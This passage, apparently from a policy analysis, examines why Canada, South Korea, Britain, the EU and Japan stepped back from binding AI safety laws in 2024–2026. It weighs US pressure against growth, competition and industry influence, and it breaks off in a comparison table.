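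Solomon said C-27 was "not gone" but that the government would have to re-examine it "in this new environment". The following week, Carney hosted the G7 summit where leaders issued their statement on AI and prosperity.

Prorogation killed the privacy and AI provisions of C-27 on the same day. A year after Solomon's speech, the government was promising a new consumer privacy law, but the safety measures in its national strategy included no successor to the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. The end of the session cannot explain why ministers planned to bring back only the privacy provisions, which suggests that leaving out the AI provisions was a choice.

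Solomon gave several reasons for caution. He warned of a "terrible productivity loss" if rules held back innovation, and claimed that adopting AI could raise Canada's gross domestic product by up to 8 percent. At a conference in Paris that week, he said he feared other states would "leapfrog ahead of us". He also wanted the government to champion Canadian companies such as Cohere, which develops large language models. His remarks within a few days therefore reflected all three structural pressures.

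In the speech that Global News reported, Solomon also argued that international constraints had not worked because neither the United States nor China wanted to accept any, and that it would be a "waste of time" for Canada to regulate alone. This argument could support either US transmission or the structural explanation. A small economy next to a much larger one has reason to avoid stricter rules than its neighbor's, whoever is president. But the United States had been more willing to accept constraints under Biden, so Solomon's argument would have been harder to make a year earlier. Canada was also under American trade pressure at the time, which may have made ministers more reluctant to pass a law that would affect American companies.

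The growth program began before Carney's government. Trudeau had already started a C$2 billion strategy for computing power, which committed up to C$240 million toward a data center for Cohere. Carney campaigned on a further C$2.5 billion for broadband and data centers, and told his ministers to deploy AI "at scale". He broke more clearly with Trudeau over rules. In his last months in office, Trudeau still stressed the need for guardrails, and his government signed the first binding international treaty on AI.

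Carney and Trudeau belong to the same party but have different priorities, and the change of prime minister may have mattered a good deal. Defending the partisan explanation by arguing that Carney moved the Liberals to the right would change the claim from which party governs to who leads it. The claim about leaders works less well for Japan, where the lawmaker who had led the LDP's work on AI in 2024 was still in charge of digital policy when the government decided against penalties.

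### Canada's strategy of June 2026

Carney announced a national strategy, "AI for All", on 4 June 2026. In a news release the next day, Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon highlights Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), officials said the strategy made "security and safety paramount", in sharp contrast to earlier complaints about too many warnings. The first of its six pillars is protecting Canadians, and in the full text, Government of Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the government promises a "safety-first approach grounded in law".

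The laws Canada's government has in mind cover privacy and online safety, including deepfakes, chatbots and the protection of children. For advanced models, the government relies on funding and cooperation. It promises C$50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute to track new risks, do technical research and evaluate models openly. It will also create a certification program for trustworthy products and "proactively work with" frontier companies to protect people and critical systems from cyberattacks and threats to national security. None of these measures would require a developer to test a model or report an incident.

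Growth remains the strategy's main purpose. The government wants 60 percent of businesses to use AI by 2034, up from 12 percent, and hopes to add 3 percent to gross domestic product. It presents safety as a way to reach these goals, because people "will not adopt technologies they consider dangerous". In an international survey cited in the strategy, Canada ranked 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI, and half of Canadians regard the technology as a threat to humanity. A government that wanted faster adoption would have to address this distrust, even if it had no other interest in safety.

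The Canadian Press' *5 things you need to know about Canada's new AI strategy* (2026) described the strategy as "light on timelines and details", so its promises are easier to judge as rhetoric than as policy. Canada's rhetoric had moved back toward safety within a year, under the same minister, but the government was still offering less than Trudeau's bill had on binding rules for AI systems in general.

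### South Korea, where the presidency changed party

South Korea is the opposite test case, because the presidency changed parties after the main AI law had passed. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act (also called the AI Framework Act) on 26 December 2024, shortly after impeaching President Yoon Suk Yeol, a conservative. Lee Jae-myung of the center-left Democratic Party won the election to replace him in June 2025.

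The Act has more force than Japan's. Companies must manage risks and ensure human oversight when they use AI in "high-impact" areas such as health care and energy, and must tell people when they are dealing with generative AI. The science ministry can investigate companies, order corrections and impose fines, but the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $21,000), a small sum for a large developer. The Act does not ban any uses of AI, and it includes measures to promote the industry.

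There is little sign that South Korea's AI policy became stricter when power moved from right to left, as it should have if the ruling party decided that policy. The Act that Lee's center-left government inherited was already mild. The government let it take effect in January 2026, as the Assembly had planned, but made it milder at first by saying that it would not impose fines for at least a year.

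This is a weaker test than it appears, because the Democratic Party already had a majority in the Assembly when the Act passed. Lee had no need to repeal or rewrite a law that his own party had supported. The case can't show what a newly elected majority would have done, because only the presidency changed hands.

The Act also counts against the view that structural pressures, or Trump's victory, pushed every government the same way. Like Japan, South Korea depends on American trade and protection and competes with China. Yet it passed binding rules seven weeks after Trump won, one day before Japan's study group published its draft. Because the Act's maximum fine was $21,000, the two countries were closer in practice than their laws suggest, but South Korea did create enforceable duties, while Japan had decided that it could do without them.

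## Did Washington export its position to other governments?

The retreats from AI safety in Britain, France, Brussels, Japan and Canada count against the partisan explanation only if those governments acted independently. If Donald Trump's administration pushed or led them to retreat, their decisions were effects of one Republican victory, and party politics explains them. This possibility, US transmission, is the best defense of the partisan explanation.

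### The argument at full strength

Other governments had made few final decisions before the American election of November 2024. Britain, the EU, Canada and Japan still had plans for binding AI rules, and within about a year all of those plans had stalled or been abandoned. Weak growth and Chinese competition were present both before and after the election, so someone who thinks Washington exported its position can argue that these pressures only made governments doubt their plans, and that Trump led them to act on those doubts.

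Washington also had the means to influence its allies, which sell to American consumers, depend on American protection and want investment from American AI companies. Under Joe Biden, the United States had led several efforts to cooperate on AI risks, including, as Kraus notes, a declaration on military uses of AI. Governments that had joined these efforts now had to continue without American leadership, and perhaps against American wishes.

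Washington could also have influenced other governments without threatening them, because a prime minister who expects trouble from Trump can shelve a law before anyone complains about it. This makes the explanation hard to refute or confirm, so the best test is to check its predictions about which governments would move, when, and on which policies.

### Four channels

Political scientists call the spread of policies between governments diffusion. In *The International Diffusion of Liberalism*, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) say it occurs when a government's decisions are "systematically conditioned by prior policy choices made in other countries". They were studying the spread of free markets and democracy in the late twentieth century, which some people also attribute to American power. Their null hypothesis, which evidence has to overturn, is that each government decides independently.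 A shock that reaches every government at once, such as the release of DeepSeek's R1 model, is not diffusion by itself.

Simmons and her colleagues distinguish four channels. One is coercion, in which a powerful state changes a weaker state's incentives so that it adopts a policy it would otherwise have refused. The evidence would be a demand backed by a threat or offer, followed by a concession from a government that had been resisting. Even such evidence can mislead, because governments sometimes want the policy they appear to be forced into. Simmons and her colleagues cite research on International Monetary Fund loans which found that governments often wanted the conditions imposed on them. A minister who already disliked an AI bill might likewise welcome the chance to blame Washington.

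Competition can spread policies without any threat. *The Global Diffusion of Public Policies* (2011) summarizes the theory that governments lower the cost of doing business to attract investment and sell exports. If this were happening, ministers would worry that companies will go elsewhere, and policies would change more among governments competing for the same investment.

Learning means that officials change their minds after seeing how a policy worked for others. In February 2025, Trump's AI policy was a few weeks old and had produced no results for them to cite. Officials could have learned from the longer American record of light regulation and large technology companies, but they could have done so just as easily under Biden.

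Emulation is copying a policy for legitimacy, because it is fashionable or a leading country has it. It should show up as borrowed words and institutions. The best candidate is Britain's decision to drop "safety" from the name of its institute, but Britain did this in February 2025, four months before the United States, so it could not have copied the American name. The British government made the change three days after hearing Vice President JD Vance in Paris, and may have guessed what the US government would like.

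In a later study, Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons found strong support for competition and emulation, and doubted that governments learn as rationally as economics textbooks assume. The public argument about Trump and AI has mostly concerned coercion, which is the easiest of the four mechanisms to check.

### What Washington demanded

In his Paris speech on 11 February 2025, Vance attacked AI safety as an idea, but he tried to persuade other governments to adopt the American approach to AI rules rather than threatening them. According to the *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit* (lmmx, 2025), he said he had come to talk about AI opportunity instead of safety, warned that large companies ask for safety rules to protect themselves from competitors, and invited other countries to follow the American model if it made sense for them. His threat concerned the treatment of American tech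 companies in general. CBS News' *Vance warns EU against AI overregulation at summit in Paris* quotes him as saying that America "cannot and will not accept" governments "tightening the screws on U.S. tech companies". He criticized two EU laws by name, the Digital Services Act, which covers online content, and the data protection regulation. He did not name the AI Act, and near the end he acknowledged that not all safety concerns should be dismissed.

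Ten days later Trump added tariffs to the threat. In a White House memorandum to his trade and finance officials, *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion and Unfair Fines* (2025), he promised to retaliate against foreign taxes or regulations that were discriminatory, disproportionate or designed to take money from American companies. He complained about digital services taxes, which governments charge on the local revenue of large online companies, about limits on moving data across borders, and about rules that make streaming services pay for local productions. He also ordered an investigation of content moderation in the EU and Britain. The memorandum does not mention AI, but he told officials to consider any regulation that could "inhibit the growth or intended operation" of American companies, and a strict AI law could fit that description.

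The AI Act appears in the National Trade Estimate, the US Trade Representative's annual list of foreign trade barriers. *Trump's USTR Puts America First* (2025), by the technology industry group NetChoice, welcomed the Act's inclusion in the 2025 edition after it was left out in 2024. The change was not entirely partisan. In 2024 another industry group, CCIA, complained that the trade office had stopped listing many barriers, and recalled that the office had previously identified the AI Act as a concern. The Commission only proposed the Act in April 2021, so Biden's officials must have raised that concern.

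The 2026 edition covers AI policies in more places, but mostly for a different reason. St. Louis (2026), in *Trump's Updated "Special Book"*, a critical account from the consumer group Public Citizen, reports that the edition includes the AI Act and the policies of five other jurisdictions, largely because they favor local AI industries. American officials objected to Japan's subsidies for domestic AI. In South Korea, according to Asia Business Daily's *Three More Pages on Korea's Digital Barriers* (2026), they objected that the government was shutting American firms out of contracts for AI infrastructure. Washington was thus opposing some of the spending Asian governments used to promote AI, which fits an effort to protect American companies' sales better than an effort to export enthusiasm for the technology.

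The clearest attack on a safety rule came in the spring of 2025. The Commission was preparing a code of practice to explain how developers of advanced models could comply with the AI Act, including its requirements on transparency and risk. Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli's *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* reported that the US Mission to the EU had written to the Commission and several European governments to oppose the code as drafted. According to MLex's *How the US government wants to rewrite EU’s code of practice*, this was a démarche, a formal diplomatic protest, in which the US asked the Commission to pause the AI Act or at least address its flaws.

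In March, Fortune (2025) reported that some of the European lawmakers who had shaped the Act feared the Commission would weaken the rules to satisfy American companies and Trump. But the Commission refused the pause. "There is no stop the clock. There is no grace period," its spokesman said that summer, as quoted by the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025). The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August as planned. The Commission may still have made concessions in the wording of the code, which was what the lawmakers had worried about.

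### A tax repealed and a deal signed

Canada's digital services tax is an example of successful US coercion. Trump's memorandum had singled out the 3 percent tax for a possible trade dispute. In June 2025 the Canadian government rescinded it to continue trade negotiations with the United States, according to *Is US Pressure Against Foreign Digital Policy Working?* (Giardini, 2025). Washington made a specific demand and a threat, and Canada gave an official reason for conceding. No similar sequence is known for Canada's AI bill, which had died in January for unrelated reasons. Ministers may well have had Trump in mind when they chose not to revive the bill, but the tax is evidence of his power over Canada in general, and only indirectly of his influence on AI safety.

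In their Technology Prosperity Deal, Britain and the United States say they intend to advance "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks" and to have their testing institutes work together on measurement, standards and the abilities of the most advanced models. The deal does not commit Britain to drop or delay an AI law. Ministers had shelved their AI bill months earlier, so the deal could have helped to keep it off the agenda but can't have caused them to shelve it.

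The equivalent deals with Japan and South Korea go a little further than the British one. The governments agree to "advancing and refocusing" the partnerships between their safety institutes and the American one, toward a shared mission of promoting innovation. The British text has "advancing" but not "refocusing", perhaps because Britain had already renamed its institute. The agreement to refocus is the closest the published deals come to an American request about safety work abroad. The institutes would still study advanced models, though, and it isn't clear from the word "refocusing" how much their work would change.

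The record shows that Washington did campaign against foreign digital rules, with AI safety a minor target outside Brussels. Kraus reports that even the renamed American testing institute was newly tasked with guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". But the administration made its heaviest threats over taxes, fines and online speech.

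### Biden's officials had lobbied Brussels too

American opposition to the AI Act predates Trump's return to office. In late 2022, while European lawmakers were negotiating the Act, the Biden administration proposed a narrower definition of AI and a broader exemption for general-purpose systems. CEPA quotes the administration's warning that some of the risk-management duties could be "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible".

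The lobbying continued after ChatGPT appeared. In May 2023, Secretary of State Antony Blinken objected to several of the European Parliament's proposals on generative AI. That autumn, his department sent European officials a line-by-line edit of parts of the Act. According to Bloomberg's *EU's AI policy will only benefit 'Big Tech', US warns*, the department argued that the law could drive away jobs and investment. It preferred to regulate the risks of how people use AI, whereas the Parliament wanted rules on how companies develop models.

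France, Germany and Italy took nearly the same position a few weeks later, arguing that the risk lies in AI's applications. So France may not have been moving as far from Washington in November 2023 as Biden's executive order on AI safety suggests. A source told Bloomberg that some European governments had echoed the American concerns, but this doesn't show who persuaded whom, and France had its own reason in the French AI company Mistral. Any American influence would have come from a Democratic administration, which doesn't support the partisan explanation.

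The parties still differed, and Biden's officials disagreed among themselves. OODA Loop reports that national security officials and some in the State Department feared that aggressive regulation would make the country lose its competitive edge, and that the split left the United States without a coherent response to Europe's plans. Bloomberg found that other officials were becoming more open to mandatory rules. Biden's government offered its comments in a spirit of cooperation, according to one source, while Trump's government threatened tariffs over digital rules. The main changes in 2025 were that the pressure became more forceful and the government lost the officials who had argued the other side.

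### Which turns came first?

| Government | Before November 2024 | After Trump's victory | Known American demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Opposed binding rules for general-purpose models; planned an investment summit | Hosted a summit whose statement left out severe risks | Reported demand to leave existential risk out of the statement |
| Britain | Left the AI bill out of its first program; commissioned a growth plan | Renamed its institute; let the bill stall | None known on the bill or the name |
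| European Commission | Received the Draghi report and orders to act on it | Withdrew the liability directive; proposed delaying high-risk duties | Pause the AI Act or address its flaws |
| Japan | Considered binding rules and set up a study group | Decided against penalties | None known before the decision |
| Canada | Let its bill move slowly | Lost the bill and did not revive its AI provisions | None known on AI, but a clear one on the digital tax |

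France is the only government in the table that had taken a firm position against binding rules for advanced models before Trump's election. In Britain and Brussels, the push for growth began before the election, but the specific decisions on AI came after it. Japan and Canada also made their main choices after the election. The timing shows that Trump did not start all of these shifts, though he may have completed several of them.

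The early movers were probably not anticipating Trump. The idea is far-fetched for France in 2023. It is possible for Britain in July 2024, when Trump was already the Republican candidate, but British ministers were still promising the bill after he won, so the prospect of his victory can hardly have deterred them.

Critch and Luke, in *The UK in the AI regulation debate*, reject the "undeniably convenient narrative" that Britain adopted Washington's position to avoid tariffs. They trace a swing between growth and caution that began under Conservative prime ministers. Theresa May treated AI as a source of growth in 2017, Boris Johnson and Rishi Sunak paid more attention to its risks, and Keir Starmer returned to something like May's approach. They also note that Labour's action plan of January 2025 presented light regulation as an advantage over stricter countries.

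They are persuasive about why Labour wanted growth but less persuasive about the bill, because ministers were still promising it when they accepted that plan. Labour's domestic priorities explain why it could give up the bill, but not why the bill became so awkward in February.

### Did more pressure produce more movement?

If American threats caused the retreat from AI safety, governments should have conceded most where Washington applied the most pressure. Giardini's study allows a rough test of this across policies. It uses a global database of digital policy to compare the eight months before Trump's tariff memorandum with the eight months after. The total number of entries fell only slightly, from 2,428 to 2,328. Developments in direct taxation, the category that includes digital services taxes, fell by more than half, and new restrictions on data flows fell by about a quarter. On AI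 rules, Giardini found only a "limited" effect, mostly in the wording of the technology deals.

Governments moved most on the policies that Washington threatened most explicitly. This pattern fits coercion quite well, but it counts against coercion as the main cause of the AI turns. Giardini does not claim that the memorandum caused the declines, and two eight-month periods can differ for many reasons. Still, the total fell by only about 4 percent, so a general lull in policymaking can't explain the drop in taxes. The trade deals reflect the same priorities. Seven of them include a commitment on digital services taxes, while Giardini lists AI rules among the subjects likely to come up in later deals.

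Comparing governments gives a less clear result. Canada, whose economy depends heavily on the United States, gave up its tax and did not revive its AI bill, as the theory predicts. South Korea and Japan do not fit the theory, since they depend on Washington to a similar degree but only South Korea adopted enforceable duties. The EU faced the most direct pressure over AI rules but kept the ones Washington had attacked most directly. It proposed delaying others in November 2025, but within weeks the US Trade Representative was threatening European service companies and warning that other countries with EU-style rules could expect the same, according to China Daily (2025).

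Britain is the strangest case because it kept its digital services tax, which Trump had threatened by name, but shelved an AI bill that he is not known to have mentioned. If Britain had simply been obeying Washington, it would more likely have done the opposite. Ministers may instead have wanted to please Washington without losing revenue, which they could do by delaying an unpublished bill but not by dropping the tax. Trump's election would then have had a real effect, but through a concession that Britain chose itself.

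### When a partisan turn changes the competition

Coercion leaves evidence, but the effect of competition for investment is harder to attribute to either party politics or structural pressure. Suppose a government can tolerate AI rules up to two points stricter than America's, on an invented ten-point scale, before it fears losing investment. It plans a law at level 4. If American rules are at level 3, the gap is one point and the law goes ahead. If a new American administration then cuts its rules to level 1, the gap grows to three points and the government drops the law, though nobody has threatened it.

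This government would have legislated if the party in power in Washington had not changed. It would also have legislated if it had not been competing for investment, because the gap between its rules and America's would not have mattered. The partisan and structural causes were both necessary, so there is no sensible way to say how much of the outcome each explains. A government that could tolerate no gap at all would have dropped the same law under either American party, because the competitive pressure alone was enough.

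The British bill is probably close to the first case, because ministers already feared losing AI companies before Trump's victory and feared it more afterwards. Evan Solomon used similar reasoning when he argued against Canada regulating alone.

Industry can also exert power through a partisan government. In February 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, called the draft European code "unworkable and infeasible". He added that the new administration was prepared to defend American technology companies, and that Meta would make sure it understood their experience. The American protest to Brussels followed within about two months. By then, Trump's memorandum had ordered his trade officials to set up a process for companies to report foreign rules that hurt them. Companies had wanted lighter rules under Biden too, but now they had a government more willing to take up their complaints.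 Chatham House's *Trump, Stargate, DeepSeek* (2025) pointed out that European governments had to face these emboldened companies while asking them for investment.

There are reasons not to overstate the role of competition over safety law in particular. Garrett and colleagues found that governments have to heed their rivals' policies when investors can see that those policies directly affect their returns, as with taxes. Labour's mild bill would have had little effect on the returns from a data center, which depend much more on electricity and planning permission. American law also changed less than the rhetoric did. Trump revoked Biden's executive order, but Congress had never passed a frontier AI law that could be repealed. In September 2025 California, where most large developers are based, adopted duties for them much like those Labour had once promised. A British minister who still feared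 being stricter than America could no longer cite California's law to support that fear.

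## Which structural pressure mattered: growth, competition or industry?

A British minister who shelved an AI bill to keep investors happy could have been worried about weak growth, rival countries or the power of large technology companies. Because the structural explanation covers all three worries, it is easy to fit to very different cases. It can attribute a retreat from AI safety to weak growth if the economy is stagnant, or to competition if it is booming. A fair test needs an indicator for each pressure that anyone can check, and a result, specified in advance, that would count against that pressure.

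| Pressure | How it would cause a retreat | Indicator | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | Ministers hope AI will raise productivity and drop rules that might slow its use | Economic growth before the turn | Fast-growing economies turn as far as slow ones, or turns come while growth is improving |
| Competition | Ministers fear that rules will leave their country behind its rivals | Shares of computing power, and the gap between the best models | Countries in the thick of the race keep or add rules |
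| Industry | Companies lobby, fund campaigns or might invest elsewhere | Lobbying and campaign money, and domestic developers with something to lose | Places with the biggest AI industry regulate it, or companies lose when they lobby hard |

### Weak growth and hopes for AI

Ministers in Britain, Japan and Canada all said AI would help their economies grow. The forecasts behind such hopes were open to challenge. *Code Dependency*, a critique from the British left by Shearer and Davies, cites the Tony Blair Institute, which used ChatGPT to judge which tasks AI could do and then predicted £40 billion in public-sector savings. Critics ridiculed the method, but ministers can act on a forecast whether or not it is sound.

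The growth figures fit this account less well. According to the International Monetary Fund's April 2025 estimates, the American economy grew by 2.8 percent in 2024, faster than any other in the G7, yet Washington's turn was the most abrupt. A government can therefore retreat without weak growth. Growth also did not generally worsen before the turns. On the same estimates, it rose from 0.4 percent in 2023 to 1.1 percent in 2024 in Britain and from 0.4 to 0.9 percent in the euro area, though Japan's economy slowed to almost no growth.

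The pressure for growth explains much less about why these governments gave up safety rules than about why they wanted more AI. Labour's manifesto had promised both faster adoption and a frontier AI law. Ministers who want growth will drop such a law only if they also believe it would slow companies down or drive them away, and that belief comes from the other two pressures, competition and industry.

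### Competition and computing power

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri dates the spread of arms-race language in AI policy to 2022. Both parties in the United States used it. The Democratic Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, warned in June 2023 that the Chinese Communist Party "could leap ahead", and in 2025 the Republican Ted Cruz said that America should not "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Unlike Republicans, Democrats tended to argue that good rules would help America lead. But the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, sees the emphasis shifting before the 2024 election, citing an October 2024 speech in which Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, presented the government as an enabler of frontier AI companies against China.

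Computing power is the usual measure of who is ahead in AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that in March 2025 the American machines in its dataset had the computing power of 850,000 Nvidia H100 chips, the Chinese machines 110,000 and those in the whole EU 50,000. The dataset covered 10 to 20 percent of the world's total, so the true numbers were several times higher. Epoch AI describes the roles of Germany, Japan and France as marginal. Britain's position is similar, and Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) notes that the frontier models and most of the computing power are still in the United States.

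*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) reports that China's LineShine came first in a June 2026 ranking of scientific supercomputers, but such machines differ from the company clusters that train most frontier models. A better measure of dependence on foreigners is who runs the data centers that other organizations rent. The ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) reports that American and Chinese companies operate more than 90 percent of those used for AI.

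These figures make fear of falling behind easy to understand. They don't show that this fear leads to deregulation, and China suggests that it doesn't have to. China is second in the race, yet since 2023 it has required security assessments before companies release generative AI to the public. Abiri reports that this delayed Baidu's chatbot by about six months. Beijing did drop a general licensing requirement from its draft rules, apparently to help its developers, so competition had some effect. But China's rules mainly protect the Communist Party's control over content, and a government may accept delays for that purpose that it would not accept for safety.

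### Why Abiri thinks the race argument fails

Abiri calls the policy he opposes the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters believe that each month gained by moving faster does more for national security than oversight could do by reducing risk, so a country should win the race before it regulates. Their case depends on three assumptions: that a lead lasts, that rules slow developers enough to matter, and that arriving first adds more security than rushing takes away. Abiri accepts the goal of national security but disputes all three assumptions.

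Abiri's best evidence is that leads disappear quickly. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between competing models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. The lead shrank even though the United States had about ten times China's AI computing power and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. Abiri attributes this to falling costs, openly released models and researchers who change jobs. The cost of running a model of a given quality fell 280-fold in about two years.

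A short lead could still be valuable. Abiri concedes that even one year of superiority might justify the sacrifice if it brought a decisive strategic benefit. Users' preferences between chatbots are also weak evidence of which country would be ahead in cyberattacks or weapons.

Abiri argues mostly by analogy when he discusses the cost of rules. Financial start-ups that joined a British "sandbox", where firms test products under a regulator's supervision, raised 15 percent more money. After Congress reformed American drug reviews, the median review time fell from 26.6 months to 9.9. These cases show that regulators can work quickly, but a sandbox helps partly because it spares firms the ordinary process, so its success also supports lighter rules. Abiri admits that bad regulation can be very expensive, and he treats the fear of losing investment, which was behind the delay to Britain's AI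 bill, as legitimate.

Abiri's last argument is that a country racing without safeguards soon gives its rivals the same dangerous abilities, because leads are short and models spread. Each country's racing therefore makes all of them less safe, which is why he calls it "mutually assured deregulation". The phrase suggests a trap in which each government gains by deregulating whatever the others do, though all would be better off if none did. Yet much of his argument implies that deregulating is a mistake even for a government acting alone. If he is right that good rules have few downsides, no government gains by deregulating, and each could stop without waiting for a treaty.

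Abiri's objections don't show that competition had no effect, because a mistaken belief can still influence a government. He thinks the belief survives because it suits companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians who want a simple story. When the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI plan in early 2025, OpenAI warned that state laws could undermine national security, and Google asked for federal preemption of state laws on frontier models. On this view, competition with China is partly an argument that industry uses. This view also allows party politics a larger role than a structural explanation normally would, because Abiri regards the race frame as "not inevitable but chosen", and different parties might choose differently.

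### How companies influence governments

Political scientists distinguish two kinds of business power. Instrumental power comes from companies' efforts to influence politics, such as lobbying and campaign donations. Structural power comes from private firms' control over where to invest. *Business Power and Social Policy* (Hacker and Pierson, 2002) explains the best-known account of structural power, by the political scientist Charles Lindblom. Voters punish politicians when jobs disappear, and jobs depend on investment, so politicians protect profits even if no company asks them to. Lindblom called the market a prison because it punishes governments automatically.

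Something like this may have happened in Britain. LabourList (2026), a site for Labour supporters, claimed that the government feared "big tech" would stop investing without its support, and had become reluctant to offend Silicon Valley. This is a critic's account of ministers' fears, but it matches what the Labour source told The Guardian about the AI bill.

*Structural Dependence of the State on Capital* (Przeworski and Wallerstein, 1988) tested the logic of this theory with a formal model. In the model, the theory is false once a policy is in place, because a government with well-designed taxes can redistribute almost any amount of income without reducing investment. But investment can fall before then, while owners expect the policy.

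Suppose, for example, that a government takes 40 percent of the profits that owners withdraw from a company, but does not tax profits they reinvest. An owner with £100 can withdraw it now and keep £60, or reinvest it at 10 percent, withdraw £110 next year and keep £66. Reinvesting still earns 10 percent, as it would with no tax. But if the tax only starts next year, the owner chooses between £100 now and £66 later, and will probably take the money now.

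Safety laws differ from taxes, but companies may likewise worry most about a rule that a government has promised and not yet defined. Labour's bill had been promised but not defined since July 2024. Canada's bill, the EU's liability directive and the EU's high-risk duties were also dropped or delayed before they took effect, while the EU kept its duties on general-purpose models, which already applied. This pattern fits Przeworski and Wallerstein's result quite well, but it is weak support because any government finds it easier to drop a law that does not yet bind anyone.

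Structural power also has limits. *Politics and the Structural Dependence of the State in Democratic Capitalist Nations* (Swank, 1992) studied 16 rich democracies from 1965 to 1984 and found that governments cut business taxes only slightly after investment fell. *Structural power and political science in the post-crisis era* (Culpepper, 2015) notes that companies also lose political fights more often than the theory implies. In 2018, the Dutch government's plan to abolish a dividend tax for the benefit of large multinationals collapsed. *How does Business Power operate?* (Babic, Huijzer and colleagues, 2022) argues from this defeat that business power depends on whether companies can leave and on what policymakers believe about them.

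Hacker and Pierson likewise treat structural power as variable. Companies have less of it when they cannot move their assets. By that reasoning, the developer of a planned data center has more influence than the owner of a finished one, and in 2025 Britain and France were both competing for planned ones. The same reasoning implies that American states should be especially reluctant to regulate, since a company can move to another state more easily than to another country, but California passed a law for frontier developers.

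### Lobbying and campaign money

The industry spent more on lobbying as the retreat approached. OpenAI disclosed spending $260,000 on lobbying the US government in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. Corporate Europe Observatory put the digital industry's yearly lobbying in Brussels at €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025. OpenAI started from a very low base, and the Brussels total covers much more than AI.

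Companies also changed what they asked for. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress that regulation was "essential". Fifteen months later, the AI Now Institute notes, the company was opposing SB 1047, a California bill with safety duties for developers of the largest models. Eight Democratic members of Congress also objected that the bill would hurt innovation, and California's Democratic governor vetoed it. Hacker and Pierson's work suggests a reason for the reversal. Companies often support the best outcome they think they can get, so the industry may have endorsed regulation in 2023 because it expected regulation anyway.

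Campaign money came too late to explain the first policy shifts. The largest fund, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. By then Trump had repealed Biden's order, Britain's bill had stalled and Japan had passed its law. The fund could have discouraged later legislation, but American campaign money cannot directly explain what British or Japanese ministers did.

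AI companies did not get everything they wanted in Britain when they faced another organized industry over copyright. The government abandoned its preferred copyright exception for AI training after 88 percent of respondents to its online survey asked for stronger protection and only 3 percent backed its plan, according to AI Central. AI companies disliked the plan too, because it let rights holders opt out. Few groups comparable to the rights holders had money at stake in a frontier safety law.

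### Can constant pressures explain a change?

The main objection to the structural explanation is that all three pressures already existed at the time of the Bletchley summit, so their presence alone cannot explain the later retreat. Defenders usually reply that the pressures grew, which we can check with some indicators.

| Indicator | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| British economic growth | 0.4% (2023) | 1.1% (2024) |
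| Best US model's lead over the best Chinese one | 9.3% (January 2024) | 1.7% (February 2025) |
| Five US technology companies' share of world AI computing | 63% (early 2024) | 71% (late 2025) |
| OpenAI's spending on US lobbying | $260,000 (2023) | $1.76 million (2024) |
| Digital industry's lobbying in Brussels | €113 million (2023) | €151 million (2025) |

The reply works for competition and industry but not for growth. Stanford HAI (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate it more than quadrupled in the 15 months between the Bletchley and Paris summits. By mid-2025, OpenAI's revenue had passed $10 billion a year. Ministers could therefore see far more investment to win or lose than in 2023.

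The investment boom continued after 2025, and Epoch AI found that capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year by 2026. Yet Canada's government moved its rhetoric back toward safety in June 2026, rather than retreating further as would be expected if more investment meant less concern for safety. The boom may have made governments more eager to attract AI companies without determining what they thought about risk.

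A steady pressure can also produce a change if something that was holding it back disappears. If the alarm that followed ChatGPT faded while the three pressures stayed the same, governments would have drifted back toward promoting AI. This answers the objection, but the change would then be in the level of alarm, not in any of the three pressures. This explanation would also account for why G7 statements before 2019 were already enthusiastic about AI.

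### What DeepSeek changed

The release of DeepSeek's R1 is the event most often cited as a sudden increase in competition. R1 reportedly matched a leading OpenAI model after a training run costing about $6 million, against roughly $100 million for American rivals, though Abiri notes that the full development cost was probably much higher. On 27 January 2025, as technology shares fell, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks wrote that R1 showed Trump "was right to rescind" Biden's order on AI. But Trump had rescinded the order a week earlier, so Sacks was using R1 to defend a decision it had not caused.

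France's 2023 stance, Japan's draft report and Britain's growth plan also came before R1. R1 could have influenced the stalling of Britain's bill, the withdrawal of the EU's liability directive and Canada's choice not to revive its AI law. There is little testimony that it did, and the Labour sources who explained the British delay did not mention China.

R1 also publicized progress that Chinese models had mostly made already. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 17.5 percentage points at the end of 2023 to 0.3 at the end of 2024, so officials who followed the field closely had reason to worry before January.

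It was also unclear what a government should conclude from a cheap Chinese model like R1. Sacks thought America needed fewer rules. Abiri thought racing was pointless if rivals could catch up so quickly. Shearer and Davies thought Britain could become a "fast follower", copying useful advances cheaply and depending less on large American companies. R1 probably made the language of competition more urgent in early 2025, but the policy that followed depended on who interpreted the model's release.

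### Do the most exposed governments turn furthest?

If structural pressure drives policy, the governments under most pressure should change course most. *Structural Power and Contemporary Politics* (Culpepper 2016) gives an example from the financial crisis, when countries with larger financial sectors paid for larger bank bailouts relative to their economies. The retreat from AI safety can be compared only roughly, because it has no single measure as clear as the cost of a bailout. The growth figures below come from the International Monetary Fund.

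| Government | Growth in 2024 | Position in AI computing | AI industry at home | What happened to binding rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.8% | About three-quarters of the world total | Most leading developers | Revoked Biden's order; had no frontier AI law to repeal |
| Britain | 1.1% | Depends on the United States | Courts American companies | Promised a bill and never introduced it |
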